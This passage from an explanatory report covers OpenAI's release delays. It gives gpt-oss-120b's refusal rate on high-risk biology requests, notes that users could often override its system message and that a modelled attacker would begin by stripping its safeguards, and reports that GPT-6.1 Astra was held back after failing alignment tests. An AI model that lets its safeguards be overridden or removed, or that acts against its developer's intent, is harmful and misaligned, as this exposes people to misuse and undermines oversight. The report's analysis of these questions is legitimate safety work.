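Three weeks is enough time for such work, which does not require rebuilding the model. The near-final model in OpenAI's study differed from the released one, so OpenAI was still making changes late in the project. The released model also refused often by the standards of open models. In 2026, Reflection put 398 high-risk biology requests to 13 models, and gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of them. Only Muse Glimmer and Beam refused more, and none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%.

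But none of this evidence shows that the improvement happened during the delay. OpenAI published no refusal scores from before and after 11 July, and the changes it listed after the outside review did not include new safeguards. If OpenAI spent the delay on safeguards in general, it still left a considerable weakness, because users could often override the system message.

Clark's recollection is credible because he ran the project, but the capability tests are much better documented in the published record. If he is right, the delay mainly helped with safeguards against people who use gpt-oss without modifying it, and the attacker in OpenAI's own study would have begun by removing those safeguards.

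OpenAI was more specific about a later delay. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model, in September 2026. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Dangerous capability alone had not ruled out a release. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and still planned to release it with stronger safeguards, which it could keep in place because it retained the weights.
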